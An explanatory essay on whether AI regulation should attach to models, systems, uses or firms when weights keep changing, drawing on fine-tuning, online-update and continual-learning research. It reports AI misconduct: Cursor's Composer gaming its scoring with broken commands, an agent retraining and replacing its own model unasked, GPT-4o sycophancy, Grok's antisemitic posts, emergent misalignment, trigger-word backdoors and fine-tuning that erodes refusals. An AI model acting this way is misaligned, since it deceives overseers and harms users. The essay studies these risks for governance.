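# Regulating AI Models, Systems or Uses When the Weights Keep Changing

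## What does it mean to regulate the model, the system or the use?

Legislators can write AI rules about a trained model, the product that contains it, the task someone gives the product, or the company behind it. They wrote most current laws when developers trained a model, released it and left it unchanged until the next version. It was then clear what a duty to test the model before release covered. This is less clear when other firms retrain the model for each customer, or when a product keeps learning from its users.

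### The parts of an AI product

A pricing tool for life insurers illustrates the difference between the model, the system and the use. An underwriter (the employee who decides which applicants to insure, and at what premium) enters an applicant's details, and the tool suggests a premium.

The tool is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called *weights* or *parameters*. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *architecture* specifies which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. The weights and architecture together make up a *model*. Lawmakers often use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations performed during training, as a stand-in for how capable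 the model is.

Few firms train a large model from scratch. Most start from a *base model* that another company has trained on broad data. This model is often *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and alter its weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset, such as an insurer's past decisions. In its simplest form, fine-tuning can change every weight and leaves the firm with a second full-size model to store.

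Training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model, is a cheap alternative to retraining the whole model. In a common form called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the network uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. A firm can therefore keep one base model and swap in a different adapter for each customer.

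The rest of the tool is ordinary software and text. A *system prompt* is standing instructions that the firm places before every request. *Retrieval* means looking up documents, such as the insurer's mortality tables, and pasting the relevant passages into the model's input. *Filters* screen inputs and outputs. A *memory* keeps notes from earlier sessions for later ones. These parts, the model and the underwriter's interface together form a *system*, which is one or more models plus whatever turns them into a working product. The *use* is the task and its setting, here the pricing of life insurance for individuals.

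### Where the model stops

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes between models and systems. *Recital 97* in its preamble treats models as essential components that need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act sets separate rules for systems and for *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products. It does not define the broader term "AI model".

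Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, tried to supply one. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. Definitions of "AI system" and related terms turned up 83 times, those of "AI model" 43 times. Most of the official wording led back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions standards bodies and the EU's drafters borrowed. (The collection leans towards English-language and European material, as they acknowledge, so other legal traditions may have drawn the line elsewhere.)

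Their test has two conditions. Something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and if it consists of trained parameters. The architecture comes along too, because weights cannot produce an output without it. Applied to the insurance tool, the test gives this:

| Part of the product | Trained parameters? | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Yes | Model |
| Adapter | Yes | Model |
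| System prompt | No | System |
| Documents for retrieval | No | System |
| Stored memory | No | System |
| Filter with hand-written rules | No | System |
| Filter trained on examples | Yes | Model, in some cases |

The last row is awkward because Sun and colleagues allow that a trained filter may count as model rather than system, yet elsewhere class output filters as system-level components. The best way to reconcile these positions is probably to call a trained filter a second, separate model. Sun and colleagues treat several trained parts as one model when the parts work together on a single output and are no use alone, but a filter can usually run by itself. An adapter does nothing without its base, so adapter and base make one model.

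Companies' own labels are a poor guide to the distinction between a model and a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering.

A firm can sometimes get the same result by changing a system's stored memory or by changing the model. Suppose an underwriter tells the tool to stop adding a surcharge for well-controlled blood pressure. If the firm saves the instruction as a note and feeds it in with later requests, it changes the system but not the model. If the firm trains the same correction into an adapter, it changes the model. Both methods might produce the same prices, but a rule that applies only when someone alters the model would cover only the second.

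Courts and regulators have already dealt with this distinction. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the capacity for sexual content came with the model. The court examined what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the configuration of safety constraints. Sun and colleagues reach the same result under their definitions because the developers had altered the system but not the model.

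Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it found that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using personal data in training. That problem concerned the model's weights, but the order applied to the service, which came back once OpenAI had added disclosures and user rights. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed the personal data from the model.

### The assumption that weights stay put

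Sun and colleagues developed their test from the OECD's (2024) *Explanatory Memorandum on the Updated OECD Definition of an AI System*, which says that a model's parameters change during the "build phase" and "usually remain fixed after deployment". Their first version had three criteria: a part of the model is a core component for producing outputs, its parameters change in training, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. They dropped the third criterion from the final version.

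Removing the third criterion is presented as a simplification, but it matters a good deal for anything that keeps learning after deployment. Under that criterion, an adapter that absorbed new corrections every night might not count as part of the model, because it kept learning. Without it, the adapter is part of the model however often it changes.

The OECD's "usually" is still fairly accurate for the largest general-purpose models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes current large language models as largely static, because a network that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. It lists *continual learning*, a model's ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge or skills after its initial training, among the developments that could disrupt regulation later. A model that was safe at release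 might become unsafe because a malicious user feeds it bad data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

The assumption fits less well further down the supply chain. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that machine-learning models are "rarely static" because, as data and user behaviour shift, a model gets worse unless someone adapts it. It adds that adaptation methods that need few resources, such as adapters, have made it much harder for regulators to track changes after deployment. So a base model may stay unchanged for years while the versions that customers run diverge from it.

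The EU AI Act does allow for some of this. It defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and its recital on models recognises that someone can fine-tune a model into a new one. Neither passage specifies how much change that takes. The component test doesn't either, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. It sorts the parts of a product at a given moment but doesn't determine whether tonight's adapter and last night's make up the same model.

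### What an anchor has to do

A *regulatory anchor* is the model, system, use or company to which a law attaches a duty. It triggers the duty, so people can find out whether the rule applies to them. It also determines who must comply and what the evidence, such as a test report, must describe.

Some legislation uses one anchor for all of this. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use California's Senate Bill 1047 as their example of regulation by model. The bill, which was vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in computing costs. The developer of such a model would have had to submit a safety plan explaining how it would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The model's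 training compute was the trigger, the tests concerned that model, and the duty fell on its developer. Goemans and colleagues point out that this kind of rule assumes a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computation and data used to train it.

When a duty falls on the system, what triggers it, what evidence it requires and who must comply tend to depend on different things. A typical example is the EU's *conformity assessment*, which checks that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For many products, the trigger is the *intended purpose*, the use and conditions that the provider declares, but the evidence is about the system as built. The *provider* must comply. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name.

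One of the bans that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act in July 2026 is a duty on use. A *deployer*, meaning a party that uses an AI system in its work, may not use one to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban depends on what the deployer was trying to do, regardless of which model the system contains or when its weights last changed. The regulation also places a duty on the system. Providers may not market a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards.

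Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply most rules for the most advanced AI to the company. For example, a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Their argument rests partly on changing weights, because a law that required disclosure for each new model would need someone to decide what counts as new. They think it makes little sense to require a new filing after every minor tweak.

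They also separate what triggers a regime from what it regulates. A statute could apply to any company that has trained one very large model, and then regulate that company's security, staffing and internal decisions as well as the model. This is why it helps to ask about the three jobs separately. A change in the weights may leave the trigger and the responsible party unchanged but still make the evidence out of date.

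### Two hundred insurers and a nightly update

The insurance tool can serve as a test case. A software firm downloads a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model and trains a separate adapter for each of 200 life insurers. The underwriters at each insurer accept some of the suggested prices and correct others. Every night the firm trains that insurer's adapter a little further on the day's corrections, and in the morning it puts the new version into service. This is an *online update*, a change to the weights of a model in service, based on data from its use.

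In the EU the product would count as high-risk. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as the high-risk uses in its sector. The EU has postponed the main duties for systems in this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so this example assumes the firm launches after that date. At least three kinds of party are involved: the company that trained the base model, the software firm as *downstream modifier* (a party that changes a model someone else built), and the insurers as deployers. How to divide the duties among them is a separate question.

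Counting the models is also hard. Under the component test, an adapter and its base form one model, so on the natural reading the firm runs 200 models that share a base, though Sun and colleagues do not discuss how to count them. With nightly updates, the firm will have put as many as 73,000 versions into service by the end of the first year.

After a year, the base weights have not changed, so any tests their developer ran before release still apply to them. The firm's own assessment covered the system with 200 adapters as they were on launch day, and none of those adapters is still in use. The firm and the declared purpose are the same. Which of these things has anyone tested, and which does the law regulate?

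## How do a model's weights change after release?

The insurance tool's weights change only when the software firm retrains each insurer's adapter, which it does every night. Other products' weights change in other ways. A regulator needs to know who made a change, whether anyone outside the company could notice it, and how many versions are now in use.

| Kind of change | Who makes it | Who can see it | How often | Can anyone undo it? | Distinct copies |
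|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update under the same product name | Provider | Provider, and others if it tells them | Every few months for GPT-4o | Yes, if the provider kept the old weights | One for all users |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Provider, on a customer's data | Both know of it, but only the provider holds the weights | When the customer orders it | Yes, by going back to the base model | One or more per customer |
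| Adapter for each customer | Firm that builds the product | That firm | Once, or as often as nightly | Yes, by removing the adapter | One per customer |
| Changes to downloaded weights | Anyone | Whoever makes the change | At any time | Only in copies one holds oneself | Unknown |
| Online update | Provider, on data from users | Provider | Every few hours to every week | Yes, but the model loses what it has learned since | One, or one per customer |
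| Continual learning | Nobody in particular, as it happens through use | Perhaps nobody, without good logs | Constantly | Only if someone saved earlier versions | Up to one per user |

From the outside, any of these can be hard to tell apart from a rewritten system prompt.

### Updates under an unchanged name

In early 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the model in about a year, all under the same name. Each update involved new *post-training*, the stage after the main training run that shapes how a model responds.

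The update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI traced this to reinforcement learning, in which a computer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this score, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, had weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

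The tests before release and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. On the Sunday night it rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could undo the change that quickly because it had kept the old weights and ran the service itself. It had not announced the update to users because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted afterwards that it had given too little information in its release notes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, all with the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

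Outsiders had to guess at the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden system prompt before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. In an account published a day later, OpenAI blamed training. Some of the differences Pliny reported may have been part of the repair.

### The same kind of failure with the same weights

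In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a software update had added outdated instructions to what Grok received with each post. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

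xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech quoted. If so, the weights were the same before, during and after the incident. A duty to retest whenever the weights change would have applied to the GPT-4o update but not to this one.

Instructions are also easier to investigate than weights. xAI's engineers ran experiments on the instructions until they found the lines responsible, then published the new system prompt. OpenAI could offer only an early assessment that several training changes had combined badly.

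Companies often change both the prompt and the weights to fix one problem. The Decoder (2025) reported that after users found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, xAI changed the prompt first and said that a fix to the model itself was "in the works". OpenAI had also changed GPT-4o's prompt before its weights, probably because a new prompt takes effect much faster than new weights.

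### Private versions and downloaded copies

A provider that keeps its weights secret may still sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets access to a private version. In principle the provider can list every version it has made and shut any of them down, while the customer can judge its version only by how it behaves. With an open-weight base model, a firm like the insurance software company holds all of this information itself, and the original developer may not know that the firm exists.

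Adapters are the easiest change to reverse because they leave the base model's weights unchanged. Reversal becomes harder once a firm merges the adapter into the base. The firm adds the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, W, and saves the sum as an ordinary weight matrix, which makes the model slightly faster to run than storing the two separately. Someone who receives only the merged matrix can't tell which part came from the adapter.

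People who download weights can also combine several models. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, whose weights are W, and change those weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂ respectively. A third developer can compute W + aΔ₁ + bΔ₂ without training, choosing a and b to set how much of each change to include. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, by Fardin Afdideh and two colleagues, calls such a model "lineage-opaque" because nobody can attribute its behaviour to either parent alone.

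In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's outputs. This weakens the link between the two models still more, because the new model may have a different architecture and share no weights with the old one. Afdideh and colleagues treat the new model as a separate one that may need its own assessment.

Commercial products use downloaded weights too. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued the model's general training on code-heavy data, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same downloaded weights.

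An AI agent can also change a model's weights. In controlled experiments reported in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on, though nobody had told it to.

### Models that train on live use

Cursor also provides the clearest public example of an online update. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on how users respond to its suggestions.

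In their simplified version, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it. Showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training towards a higher average therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The model they describe made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

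This type of training needs data generated by the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data before it can update the weights again. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows at most 12 to 16 updates a day. Most providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a named model every few months.

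Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, which carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions into scores and adjusts all the model's weights, whereas the insurance firm trains only an adapter. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own coding benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a trial with Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

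Training on live use also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid low scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the scoring. As with GPT-4o, tests before release protected only against the problems someone had thought to measure.

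In these accounts, each new version replaces the last, so everyone on the same setting uses the same current model. That may change, because Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Composer could then have many versions that change separately, like the 200 in the insurance example.

### How long a change lasts

Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 techniques for changing a trained model along six dimensions. The most useful one for regulators is *persistence*, or how long the change lasts. Apart from a category for methods that only alter how developers prepare training data, the possibilities are these:

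| Persistence | What happens | Example | What a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session-ephemeral | Added text disappears after the request or session | A user's prompt | Tests of inputs and outputs |
| Transient | Weights or internal signals change briefly, then return to normal | Adapting to unusual input while running | Evidence that the reset works |
| Version-persistent | The weights stay the same, but a saved part of the system changes | A new system prompt | A record of versions and tests of each |
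| Scheduled permanent | Weights change at planned intervals | Monthly retraining | Tests on a schedule agreed in advance |
| Bounded cumulative | Weights take in a fixed list of new tasks, one after another | Learning five named inspection jobs | Limits agreed in advance |
| Ad-hoc permanent | Weights change when an event or a developer's decision prompts it | An emergency patch | A new check of that change |
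| Unbounded cumulative | Weights keep absorbing new data with no set end | Learning from a live stream | Continuous monitoring and logs |

Grok's faulty instructions were a version-persistent change. The GPT-4o update fits best under ad-hoc permanent changes, because OpenAI retrained the model when it had improvements to release rather than on a fixed schedule.

Whether a change persists matters because a test report describes the model at one moment. A user's prompt doesn't change the weights, so the report stays current. Monthly retraining makes the report outdated on a known schedule, so a regulator can ask for a new one each time. When the weights update continuously on live data, the report starts going out of date immediately, and nobody can predict what the weights will become.

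Overall accuracy may not reveal the change. Afdideh and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate on a benchmark while becoming inconsistent in unusual cases. The insurance tool might have the same average pricing error in March as in February but quote a different premium to the same applicant with a rare heart condition.

The categories overlap for products like this one. The insurance firm updates its adapters every night, so the change looks scheduled. But it is also unbounded, because each night's training builds on the last and the corrections never end. Cursor's models are hard to classify for the same reason, and the taxonomy acknowledges that the line between retraining and continual learning blurs when updates are small and frequent. The unbounded label is probably more important for a regulator. It can use a timetable to decide when to test, but how far the model may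 have moved from the version it first assessed depends on the accumulated training.

### Continual learning in late 2026

Cursor's updates still fall short of continual learning in a general-purpose model. Its engineers pool data from many users, train a new version and test it, and the weights stay fixed until they release that version. Trajectory, a start-up that sells self-improving AI to other companies, was updating its models once a week, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*. The weights of those models also stayed fixed between updates.

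Telling an ordinary chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls this a good thing for now, because if every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

Wilf-Townsend (2025) noted in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that, as of December 2025, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. That still seems to have been true ten months later, when Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026) described language models as "largely static" once deployed.

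Some products that sound like continual learning leave the model's weights unchanged. In May 2026 Anthropic launched "dreaming" for AI agents, which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and tidies up stored memories. The agent may get better at its job, but the improvement is in its saved notes, which are part of the system rather than the model.

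Continual learning is further along in narrow models. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported that the machine-vision company MVTec added a continual-learning feature to its software in 2026 so that the software could adapt to changing production lines. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual-learning methods on maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. The model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and the factory couldn't keep all its past sensor data for retraining. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning. However, the study used recorded data, and a model that predicts machine faults has far fewer skills to lose than a chatbot.

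The main obstacle for language models is still this loss of old skills, known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Google researchers have built prototypes that try to prevent it. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In the resulting design, some blocks of weights change often and others rarely, so recent information can move gradually into the slower blocks.

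*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later prototype that adds a sleep phase. The model takes in new data while "awake". During "sleep", it activates spare weights and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing weights have learned. It then generates practice material and trains on it without human supervision, a step the paper also calls dreaming, although here it does change the weights. The method helped in experiments on learning new facts and on sequences of tasks, but the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

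A model can be designed without separate training and testing periods. If a company sold such a model, there would be no finished version to test before release.

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a small prototype, built by one independent researcher, that aims to keep some control over a model that never stops learning. All training takes place in a working copy, which replaces the version in service only if it scores higher on recent examples not used in training. Each replacement is a definite event that an auditor can inspect, but the safeguard depends on the quality of the examples. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had also done well on the tests OpenAI chose to run.

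How soon any of this will reach general-purpose products is uncertain. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, and considers forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that trust is a problem as well as technology, because companies would first need good answers on privacy, data poisoning, audits and rollback. It tentatively predicts that learning in the weights will take hold first in high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that already fits code suggestions.

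If models begin to develop with each person who uses them, Wilf-Townsend expects there to be at least as many models as users. The insurance firm would then have a different model for every underwriter, and those models could change during the working day.

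## Does a safety test of the released model still hold after the weights change?

A duty to test a model before release is useful only if the results still describe the model people later use. For the insurance tool, the reasoning is that the base model's developer tested the weights it released, and each insurer's version resembles those weights, so the developer's results apply to each version too.

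A safety test of the released model holds for a modified version only if both behave alike in whatever the test measured. It is easy to check whether the developer ran the test, but harder to establish that the versions are alike, because two models with similar weights can still behave differently. An adapter, for example, is small, but firms pay for it because it can change what a model does.

Governance practice often assumes that a model's safety survives later adaptation. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* that safety assessments usually rely on this assumption because they cover only the base model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) instead proposes that each published model come with a "Safety Card" stating that its findings apply "only to this specific release". Anyone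 who fine-tuned or merged the model would have to test it again.

### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Most experiments on this question measure refusals. Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a fraud, and researchers count how often a model complies anyway. In an early paper, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models on several popular datasets with nothing harmful in them made the models comply with harmful requests significantly more often.

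In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada looked at how dependable this result was. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of everyday questions and answers, each with 14,624 examples and no questions about safety. They repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, and saved the weights after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each saved version 440 harmful requests, and a separate AI model judged whether the answers gave substantial help. The fine-tuned versions complied substantially more often than the original in every case.

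They also tested whether any further training weakens a model's refusals, whatever the data. They had the Llama model answer the training questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. It complied with harmful requests much less often than after training on human answers, and only slightly more often than before the training. So the new content, or its format, seems to cause most of the increase. This is a concern for the insurance tool, because its nightly training data consist largely of cases where an underwriter thought its answer was wrong.

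*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* used 5,000 real pairs of customer support messages from a booking company, which are closer to the data a commercial product would use. Before fine-tuning, the models gave a strong refusal to 42.6 per cent of harmful requests on average. Afterwards the figure was in single digits. The drop was largest when the messages contained personal data, which an insurer's past decisions are also full of. Models fine-tuned on messages with personal data also gave harmful answers that leaked personal data at double-digit rates.

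Good performance at the intended task does not show that a model is still safe after fine-tuning. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes experiments in fine-tuning on harmless data translated into nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings. The size of the effect depended on both the training language and the test language, and general capability scores did not reflect it. *SPQR* (2025) reports a similar result for image generators, where picture quality often held steady or improved after fine-tuning while harmful output returned.

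### Results that point the other way

Three of the four Canadian researchers later took part in a broader study with more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) objected that the training settings in earlier experiments were more or less arbitrary. They fine-tuned four models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters on one general dataset and on four tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions, which let them see when a model had learned the task. They asked each version 1,840 harmful questions.

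On the four checkable tasks, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. The final versions were usually the most accurate, so a firm would probably pick one of those. By the end of training, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and Qwen-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers, had improved. Only the smallest model, Llama-1B, ended up worse on average.

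Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure safety. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and the AI judge marked many of these replies as unsafe even though they were harmless. Two judges, one looking for harmful content and the other for compliance, also reached different conclusions about the same models. Results can also vary with the random seed. In Fraser and colleagues' least stable case, versions of the Llama model that differed only in the seed complied with anywhere from 73 to 82 per cent of harmful requests.

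In the largest comparison, Khan and colleagues tested 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal ones, some of them alongside their base models. Ordinary fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, but the same model often improved on one test and got worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their originals and found that UltraMedical had become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe.

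Refusals may not be the right thing for an insurer to measure, since it should worry more about unfair treatment of applicants. Fine-tuning can change that too. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on programming exercises made it better at Python but also increased its score for stereotype bias. Training on medical questions lowered truthfulness scores. In another setting, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were measuring.

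Taken together, these studies suggest that a regulator can't tell from the base model's score whether fine-tuning has made the new version safer or less safe, or by how much, so they don't support a general rule that fine-tuning makes models unsafe. If fine-tuning always lowered the score by about ten points, a regulator could require a ten-point margin at release. Because the effects vary so much, someone has to test the new version.

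### Training on one task can change conduct elsewhere

Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that retesting only what the fine-tuning was meant to change isn't enough. The term describes cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The new version wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

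In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depended on the intent implied by the training examples as well as the code.

The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed the refusal tests described above. They gave bad answers more often when a question resembled the training data in format. Researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request, and a tester who didn't know the word would be unlikely to discover the misbehavior.

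Later work has qualified the finding. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result on GPT-4o and repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They noted that the 20 per cent figure came from eight questions chosen after the fact because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate had been 6 per cent. Their own test used 240 prompts and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate this effect from the general degradation caused by fine-tuning.

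Only two of the 12 models, the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size as the insurance tool's base model, became misaligned in one run but not the other, though only the random seed differed. So even a firm that trained all 200 adapters the same way couldn't safely test one and assume the other 199 matched it.

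Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the affected models had mostly learned the programming task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful. In their experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance on the task kept improving after misalignment had begun to appear, so there was no obvious point at which to stop. The two teams used different models and different measures, and the disagreement may come down to that. Even where stopping early works, however, someone has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop. It makes retesting more useful but doesn't replace it. (One early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, also behaved much like the fully trained version under hostile prompting.)

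A firm cannot rely on inspecting the training data either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which models became misaligned after learning to exploit loopholes in how their work was scored, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

Why this happens is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three families of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, the model infers the intent behind the data, or the training process itself is responsible. Experiments have differed too much in data and methods to show which explanation is right. Until that is settled, nobody can say in advance which fine-tuning jobs are safe to leave untested.

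### Which results survive, and can a quick check find the rest?

Some test results should still hold after the weights change, such as those for controls outside the model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can stay in place. If the insurance tool has a hand-written filter that blocks any premium outside a fixed range, last year's test of the filter still holds, whatever the adapter has learned since. But Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that monitors tuned to the released model may miss new kinds of failure once the model changes.

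Tests of what a model can do also hold up better after fine-tuning than tests of what it agrees to do. Developers sometimes test a version without safety training as well as the one they release. If that version can't help with a dangerous task, it matters much less whether a customer's later fine-tuning weakens the refusals. But the result can still become outdated, because fine-tuning can also add abilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) treats adding abilities and weakening safeguards as two separate ways in which later modifications can undermine rules aimed at the original developer.

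For everything else, whether retesting is practical depends on how much work it takes. Putting the Canadian team's 440 requests to all 200 adapters would produce 88,000 answers a night, a modest load for a firm that already retrains every adapter nightly. Noise is the bigger problem, because Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied noticeably even when they repeated the test on the same model. If compliance with harmful requests rose by a tenth of a percentage point each night, the firm would not detect the change by comparing each version with the previous night's, but after a year the rise would total about 36 points. The firm would need to compare each new version with the one it assessed at launch.

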